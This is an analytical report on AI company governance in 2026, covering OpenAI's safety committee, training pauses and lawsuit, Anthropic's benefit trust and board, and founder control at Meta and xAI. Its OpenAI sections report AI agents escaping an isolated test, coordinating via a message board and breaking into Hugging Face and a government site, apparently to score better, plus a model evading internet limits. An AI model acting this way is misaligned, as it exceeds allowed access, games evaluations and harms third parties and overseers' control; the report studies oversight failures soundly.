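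Under the memorandum, the PBC must supply the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. If the SSC lacks staff, the most likely explanation is that the nonprofit's own directors have not insisted on them. However, the detailed agreement on these services is secret, so the SSC may have more help than outsiders can see. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates what the memorandum says by treating proper staffing of the SSC as an express requirement. Staff borrowed from the PBC would have a conflict of interest, because they would be checking their own employer.

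The campaigners at Not For Private Gain also think that most of the directors have ties that could affect their judgement when the mission conflicts with the company's financial interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. Adam D'Angelo, the only independent director to keep his seat in 2023, holds shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the October 2025 agreement. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

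These commercial ties are a more obvious problem for decisions about contracts than about releases. A director with shares in a supplier gains when OpenAI buys from it, and delaying one model for two weeks would hardly change that. The director might still hesitate to support a long halt that slowed OpenAI's growth and so reduced its orders. No public evidence shows that a commercial tie has changed any SSC decision, but very little about those decisions is public, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

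A committee without its own staff also relies on employees to report problems. In October 2026, three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They maintain that they acted in good faith and within the company's rules at the time. They have an interest in that account, and outsiders cannot easily judge it. If they are right about the fear, though, the SSC will hear about fewer problems, and some models may be released on time only because nobody objected.

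### OpenAI's answer and the missing report

OpenAI does not seem to have replied directly to the complaint about staff. Its most relevant answers are Kolter's testimony and the appointment of Christiano. In announcing the appointment, the nonprofit argued that its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The appointment also gave OpenAI the second nonprofit-only director that the agreement required. *OpenAI Report Card* describes this as the bare minimum at the last minute. The first half of that criticism is fair, since OpenAI added only one such director, but the appointment came nearly seven weeks before the deadline.

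In November 2026, OpenAI also began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine how well its models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. These evaluators are not SSC staff, but if they can report to the committee directly, its members will have technical advice that does not pass through OpenAI's managers, which would answer much of the campaigners' complaint.

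That same month, California's attorney general sued both the PBC and the nonprofit over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so a court could decide the case without ruling on whether OpenAI has kept to the memorandum.

The memorandum also requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating progress toward its mission. Counting from the restructuring, the first was due in late October 2026, but none had appeared by early December. The clause gives no exact date, so OpenAI may not accept that the report is late. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose when and how the SSC has delayed models, how the committee learned of safety incidents, and what staff and money the committee has. The attorneys general may already know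 some of this, because OpenAI promised California regular meetings with directors and senior managers. The public may have to wait longer, since the report only has to show progress toward the mission, which OpenAI could do without mentioning any delays.

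## The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its model training twice in the second half of 2026. The first pause followed an attack in July, when OpenAI's own AI agents, while taking a test of their hacking ability, got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face and several other services, apparently to do better on the test. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

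The main problem on the human side was that the people who noticed the agents' behaviour did not decide whether the tests should continue.

### The warnings in May and June

The first warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had been leaving messages since May 12. The model mainly responsible for the later attack was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so no launch review was coming up that might have brought the team's observations to senior managers.

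On June 27, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. They seem to have had the authority to stop it, since they considered doing so. They may not have known about the May observations, which would have made the alert look like the second sign of a continuing problem. An OpenAI employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That may explain why the alert did not alarm anyone, even though a history of related incidents was a reason for alarm.

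On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed a known weakness and rebuilt the server. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. But the company's responders had traced suspicious activity to that board only eight days before the incident opened. This was very likely a failure of management, because the information did not reach the people who needed it.

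The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to defend than the one on June 27, because by July 7 the agents had brought down a server and the security team had found exposed credentials. Someone could reasonably have asked why the agents were behaving this way before letting them continue. Waiting a few more days would have delayed one set of tests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, so many managers were probably busy, but there is no evidence that the launch hurried the decision.

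### The week before OpenAI recognised its part

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of July 11 and 12. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. On July 19, a security alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the tests, 22 days after its staff had first decided not to stop them. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20 and disclosed the link on July 21. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from July 11.

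OpenAI already had software that could have helped. Its chain-of-thought monitors check the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and OpenAI used them on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors based on the incident. An alert also might not have stopped the breach, since staff had received one on June 27 and let the test continue.

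Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter, telling Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). He had good reason to be angry, but OpenAI largely conceded his point when it wrote that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

Reporting was slow in another case too. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, but the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. European law might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack sooner. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented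 the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market, and the main model in this attack never was.

Independent evidence about what the agents did is much better than independent evidence about why nobody stopped them, because almost everything public about the managers' decisions comes from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates leave out the May observations, the decision of June 27 and most of the time it took OpenAI to recognise its part.

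### What the board knew

There is no public evidence that any director knew about the warnings before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had heard of the earlier failures to contain agents, or had any part in the decisions. On July 24, OpenAI told Fortune that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Such oversight is a sensible job for directors, but it began after the attack.

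The committee could hardly have judged the June alert in time by itself, since its members are part-time and on-call staff had to decide quickly. But it could have asked for a regular list of every case in which an agent got around its restrictions. By late June that list would have had at least two entries about the same message board. An expert director would have been more likely to see why those entries mattered, but only if managers had compiled the list.

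OpenAI's announcement of the August pause uses "we" throughout, so outsiders cannot tell whether directors asked for it, approved it or were only told about it. Paul Christiano, the committee's alignment researcher, joined in September, after the summer's decisions but before the second pause.

### The first pause and the run held until August 28

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from working in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

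| What OpenAI stopped | When | Product most likely to feel the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that could run code or reach the internet | From just after the incident, with different restart dates | GPT-6 Astra and later models |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | GPT-6 Astra |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Models after GPT-6 Astra |
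| Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra and later models |

According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. Work on customer products continued. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, which must have left some other projects with fewer people, although the company did not say which ones.

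Not all of this lost time can be blamed on the break-in. OpenAI would have had to secure its research systems for Astra anyway once it decided, on August 7, that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The dates suggest that the break-in mattered more than this implies. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts the first halt in July, before the decision about Astra. OpenAI also has an interest in describing the pause as careful planning for a powerful model rather than as the result of a mistake. The hold on the largest run is more ambiguous, because the concerns about Astra might have been enough to justify its last three weeks, from August 7 to August 28.

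Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack. This figure leaves out the engineers' time, the idle research systems and any revenue lost to model delays, so the full cost was presumably much higher.

OpenAI estimated in August that the ongoing monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot. If OpenAI had no spare capacity, a project that needed ten weeks of computing, all of it monitored, would take about twelve weeks. The real delay should usually be smaller, because part of the computing in a training run goes into updating the model, which does not need this kind of monitoring. OpenAI can also buy more computing power instead of accepting the delay.

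### The September pause

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and said it was introducing a new process for staff to report problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four days later, a model in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot while trying to answer a research question.

TechSpot reported that this time OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody halted the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's rule is that staff pause an activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the rule covered this alert, they were about two hours late.

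OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and testers had attacked the system again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from September 20 to October 1, or 11 days. The wider halt may have been shorter, because in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said it had first stopped the run in question and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. Condon reported that the decision came within hours of other disclosures on Friday, September 25. If so, most of the work stopped for about six days.

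The September pause was more clearly a choice than the August one. A single model had reached a chatbot, and OpenAI had already stopped it. The other runs could have continued, but OpenAI halted them because they might have had the same weakness. It also decided to start a new run instead of resuming training of the model involved. How much work this lost depends on how far the old run had got. If that run began on August 28, for example, OpenAI would have lost 23 days of work.

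### New procedures

OpenAI changed who can stop work and how quickly. In August it promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can halt a run or approve restarting it. These rules would have helped on June 27 and July 7. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*.

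OpenAI also changed its technical controls after the September failure. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in these controls. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

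OpenAI wants safety cases to become part of these decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

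OpenAI said its safety case at the time of the September incident had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Writing down the assumptions did not prevent the escape, but it made it easy to see which safeguard had failed. A safety case would have been less useful in June, when nobody had brought the relevant facts together.

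These procedures could slow future releases a little, since each review takes time and may find a problem. They could also prevent longer delays, because managers who can stop one run quickly and reliably are less likely to have to stop all of them.

### Whether the public waited longer

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 56 days after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 75 days after that. These two intervals, which include the training pauses, averaged 65.5 days, compared with 67 days for the previous five intervals between main models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. Someone looking only at the release dates would have no reason to suspect that OpenAI had paused training.

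The pauses may still have delayed both models. If the delays that OpenAI acknowledged pushed Astra's release back by three weeks, the company would otherwise have launched it on August 13, 35 days after GPT-5.6. That interval would have been unusually short but possible, since GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after 29 days. The safety work may have extended it to a more normal 56 days.

The September pause could have directly added at most 11 days to the interval for GPT-6.2 Astra. Without those days, the interval would have been 64 days, which is also normal. The pause could have caused no delay if the people finishing the model had other work to do while the systems were down. It could also have caused a delay of more than 11 days if it led to a queue for computing power when the systems restarted.

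Public releases did not measurably slow, but internal work did, and OpenAI called that slowdown costly. The difference makes sense because the models closest to release needed the least further training. The largest training run was for later models, and any delay to those may not have reached customers by December. OpenAI never withdrew a product over the break-in, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model it launched on July 9, had played a smaller part in the attack.

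### Weak management or a well-timed stop

One reading of these months is that poor management caused a major delay. Stopping the test on June 27 would have paused only one evaluation. Because staff let it continue, OpenAI later had to halt research across the company, investigate a break-in that spanned several companies' systems, and answer a Senate inquiry. Stopping the test might not have been enough, however. If OpenAI had then fixed only the fault it could see, as it did in July, the agents might have found another way out.

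On the other reading, OpenAI's managers deserve credit for stopping at all. No government ordered either pause, and in September the company halted its most important research over an incident that did little known harm. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company had also paused its staff's use of a model on another occasion, then restored limited access after improving the safeguards. The time between a warning and a halt improved from 22 days in the summer to less than three hours in September, even though the automatic shutdown did not work.

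Management deserves less credit for pausing because lawmakers and safety experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and a third serious incident would have badly damaged a company preparing to sell shares. Pausing research for two weeks is also much easier when customers can keep using existing products. A pause that delayed a launch OpenAI had already announced would be a better test of management.

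Similar incidents at other developers make it harder to blame OpenAI's managers for everything. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left the models without proper isolation, though it considers OpenAI's case the most serious. These companies have quite different boards and executives, so part of the problem is probably that AI agents improved faster than anyone's habits for supervising them.

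The public evidence fits the first reading better for the summer and the second better for the autumn. Better managers would probably have avoided the emergency in July. They would still have had to do the security work in August, because Astra required much of it, but they could have scheduled it without stopping so much other work. The damage to Hugging Face was already done when OpenAI decided to pause. The decision may have prevented another attack, but nobody can measure that.

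### California's lawsuit

California's lawsuit of November 16 raises a similar question. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reported the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The warnings of May and June support the state's case, as does OpenAI's admission in August that the incident "should never have occurred".

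OpenAI's public account also contains a possible defence. The company called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote that it had tested the isolated environment beforehand and that the agents had exploited previously unknown flaws. A court might accept that nobody could have foreseen the particular route but still find that staff should have expected some kind of escape, since they had already seen agents reach the internet in May.

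Two days after the state sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the changes it had made since July. It now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and it acknowledged that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. These changes may persuade a judge that the danger has passed, but the state is seeking an injunction as well as penalties. OpenAI made both of its 2026 pauses voluntarily, but an injunction could give a court a say in how the company tests its models and might force another pause.

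## Anthropic's board and the trust that elects its directors

Anthropic also had security incidents in 2026, but its leadership has been much steadier than OpenAI's. All seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, still share control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of its directors and is the main source of outside supervision.

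### How the trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but its founders did not think that was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public. The trust is meant to provide that accountability. Its trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect a growing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement. The trustees can now fill four of the seven board seats.

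Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They consult Anthropic about candidates, so management has some influence over who supervises it. Four of the five seats had occupants in late October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
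- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. He joined in July 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. He joined in October.

None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among their fields of expertise. Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist now on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first five trustees, of whom only Shah remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-offering document, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems fair. Bernanke, like the two bankers on OpenAI's board, has experience of financial risk rather than of testing models.

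Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, took the fifth seat in January 2026 and left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees cannot own shares in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes for a job there still has a reason to stay on good terms with management. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

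### The directors

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who elected each director as of October 7, 2026, shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

| Director | Elected by | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common stockholders | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | Co-founder and president; chairs the board |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders | Partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm |
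| Reed Hastings | Trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Trust | Former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trust | Physician; chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| Vacant | Trust | Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, resigned in May 2026 |

These directors know a lot about running large organisations, experience that critics said OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. Narasimhan's experience may be the most relevant to releasing a model. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and a drug company must satisfy a regulator that a medicine is safe before selling it. But Dario Amodei, whom the other directors are supposed to supervise, knows the most about frontier AI. His sister chairs the board and works under him as president,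 so she is not independent either.

Narasimhan's appointment in April gave the directors elected by the trust a majority of four to three, but they lost it between two and seven weeks later, when Kreps left in May. From then until at least October 7, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the chief executive can normally break a tie. The trustees were free to appoint a replacement, so the lapse reflects how they used their power more than how the trust was designed. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the board's "authorized members", which would include any empty seats.

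### What stockholders can change

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale of shares. A single Class F share, held by a company the seven founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors share the other 49.9%, and the filing states that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

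The founders can decide how to vote their share only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The founders' share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would matter much more after the founders' share expired.

Whether stockholders can get rid of the trust is harder to establish. Before the offering, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent. Any way to dismantle the trust without their consent must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish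 the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and lets them vote only on certain limited matters. Requiring their agreement protects the trust from a few founders acting alone, but it may not help much in a crisis. If Anthropic's staff backed the Amodeis as OpenAI's staff backed Altman in 2023, they could vote to overrule the trust as well as threaten to resign.

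### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under its 2025 text, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, whether its safeguards are adequate and whether to release it. Before going ahead, they must give the board and the trust their reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, but neither has to approve individual releases.

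Anthropic rewrote much of the policy in February 2026, so the reports may have changed, but the trustees still seem distant from such decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the share-offering document, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed.

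Both accounts can be right if the trust acts through the directors it elects. The company must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares to someone else. loops assumes that the notice exists so that those directors can stop a step the trustees oppose. They can do so only if they have enough votes, which they did not during the summer of 2026. OpenAI's safety committee has a clearer power, because it can halt a release itself.

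### Seven founders and a steady pace

Anthropic's share-offering document lists the same seven people who founded the company in 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. OpenAI lost many senior managers between 2024 and 2026. If stable leadership speeds up product releases, Anthropic should have released models more often than OpenAI.

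The table gives its main models by the dates of its launch announcements and leaves out smaller or cheaper versions.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 56 |
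| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | |

The last two intervals are blank because Anthropic also released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 during 2026. Anthropic's *Announcements* gives the date for Fable 5.2.

The five intervals in the table average 69 days. OpenAI's main models came out an average of 72 days apart between GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5.2 that December. The two companies released models at about the same rate, although Anthropic kept all its founders and OpenAI lost many of its leaders. The three-day difference is far too small to attribute to anything, especially since counting one more model for either company would change it.

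Even if Anthropic had been twice as fast, it would be hard to say why. It might have had more computing power or chosen a method that happened to work. Speed may also lead to stable leadership, because success gives founders a reason to stay and people leave failing companies more readily. Each of Anthropic's founders held about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

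Regular releases are not guaranteed to be good either. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. This happened even though the same seven founders were there throughout. The quarter was difficult only by the standards of AI companies, since revenue still grew by 45%.

The membership of Anthropic's trust and board has been less stable than the rest of the company. In 2026 the trust gained three members, one trustee left to join management, and a director resigned after about two years. None of these changes visibly affected a release. Trustees and outside directors do not build models, so their departure is more likely to weaken the checks on a product than to delay it.

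### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

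This delay was deliberate and fairly long. The public got a model of the same class on June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The wait was six to ten weeks, depending on which day in April one counts from. The decision may not have caused all of that wait, because Fable 5 was a newer model and Anthropic would have needed some time to prepare it anyway.

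Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, which counts against the view that companies stop holding a model back as soon as a competitor launches. It is weaker evidence against the view that companies always put profit first, since Anthropic could still sell its other models, and offering an unusually powerful one to a few large organisations is good publicity. Nothing public suggests that the board or the trust asked for the restriction, and the executives may well have made the same choice without the trust.

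### The government's limits in June and July

On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). 杨's article on Bernanke's appointment, *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, reported that the disagreement concerned the products' cybersecurity. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models.

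Measuring Anthropic's pace by launch dates would miss this delay, because Fable 5's launch date is still June 9. Customers who had started using it lost access for nearly three weeks. Neither turmoil among the managers nor a vote by the directors caused the interruption. Better managers might have settled the government's concerns before launch, and the same weeks might then have appeared as a delay the company chose, but it is not clear that they could have known what the government would demand. Liddell, who had worked in Trump's White House, was already on the board, and his experience did not prevent the order.

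OpenAI faced a milder version of the same constraint. At the government's request, it limited access to GPT-5.6 before releasing it generally on July 9. The wait for GPT-5.6 was 28 days longer than for GPT-5.5. If the limits caused all of the difference, the government would have delayed OpenAI longer than it delayed Anthropic, but development could easily account for some of the difference.

A June executive order had asked developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It described the arrangement as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice, and the order to Anthropic makes that hard to dispute. One company had stable leadership while the other's second most senior executive was on medical leave, yet both had to restrict a new model within a few weeks of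 each other. Comparing their release dates that summer would therefore reveal very little about their managers.

### Whether the trust has been tested

Critics doubt that the trust would hold out against serious financial pressure. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, experts observed that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

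The restriction of Mythos Preview was a small test of this kind, but one can easily imagine a much larger one. Mowshowitz reads the share-offering document as making AI that helps to build better AI the core of Anthropic's business plan, and as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A trustee who thought this work too dangerous would have to choose directors willing to stop the company's main project while competitors continued. The founders and employees might then try to overrule the trust.

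Anthropic maintains that the trust has provided "impartial oversight" since early in the company's history. It can point out that the trustees own no shares in the company and that its status as a public benefit corporation gives directors some protection. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, drew a comparison with Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer whether or not they trusted him to run the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. That argument applies well to a sale of the company, which is rare, but is less useful for deciding whether to test a model for another month.

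Anthropic has also been more open than OpenAI in reporting on its public benefit. OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) had not appeared by early December. Anthropic's report sets out how the company defines success, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and closes with a commentary from the trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei wrote that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's progress "on faith". But the company chose the measures and assessed itself against them, as the critics had complained. Outsiders would learn more about whether the trustees could ever stop the company from doing something if the trust agreement were published.

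Anthropic's security incidents of 2026, in which poorly isolated models got into other organisations' systems, were a more ordinary kind of failure. A trust that elects directors has little direct control over how an engineer configures a test environment. The reports trustees receive before a release might not have helped either, since a model can cause damage during testing, before the report is written.

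The trustees had an empty seat to fill from May onwards, and they could still have made such mistakes less likely by choosing a director who knew computer security and would ask how staff checked that each test was isolated.

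## Founder control at Meta and xAI

Anthropic's seven founders can direct their votes only when a majority of them agree, but Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI need nobody else's agreement. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026. If founders decide faster than boards, Meta and xAI should release models more often than OpenAI and keep to their release dates.

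### What the directors can do

Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes at Meta and about 14% of the economic interest, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investors' network. With that majority, no such proposal can pass without his support. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) recommends voting against equal votes, arguing that the present structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. The board also opposed publishing the voting results by share class, which would have shown how ordinary shareholders voted.

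Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so the directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg. He could then use his votes to replace them, even if the whole staff took their side. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, reversed their dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 because the staff and Microsoft opposed it.

SpaceX's directors lack even the formal power to remove Musk. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), only holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove him as a director, chair or chief executive, and he holds most of those shares. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Reuters reporters Wang and Binnie that this provision is "not common", because companies usually let the board remove a chief executive. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to five of the eight. The Council of Institutional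 Investors objected in a letter (CII, 2026) that this right lasts as long as any Class B share exists.

Reports of Musk's share of the votes differ. Fortune (2026) reported 85%, citing the company's May filing. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described a letter in which pension-fund overseers put his share at 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. Either voting share is enough for Musk to win any ordinary vote.

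Directors who cannot overrule a founder can still advise him, and he may well listen if he respects them. They can also embarrass him by resigning. But there is no public evidence that directors at Meta or xAI have tried to delay a model's release.

### What the directors know

Meta counts 11 of its 12 directors as independent, and several founded or run technology companies, including Stripe, Dropbox and DoorDash. Charles Songhurst's biography is the only one in the proxy statement that mentions AI among the reasons for the director's seat. Songhurst, a technology investor, chairs the risk and strategy committee that Meta set up in 2025. The committee's other members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the investor John Arnold and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Andreessen and at least one other director studied computer science, but none of the biographies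 mentions AI safety or testing models for dangerous capabilities.

Some of the directors Meta classifies as independent have past ties to Zuckerberg. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that nominates directors, was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy he founded with his wife. Songhurst and Patrick Collison of Stripe both advised Meta before they joined the board. A director with such a history may find it harder to oppose Zuckerberg.

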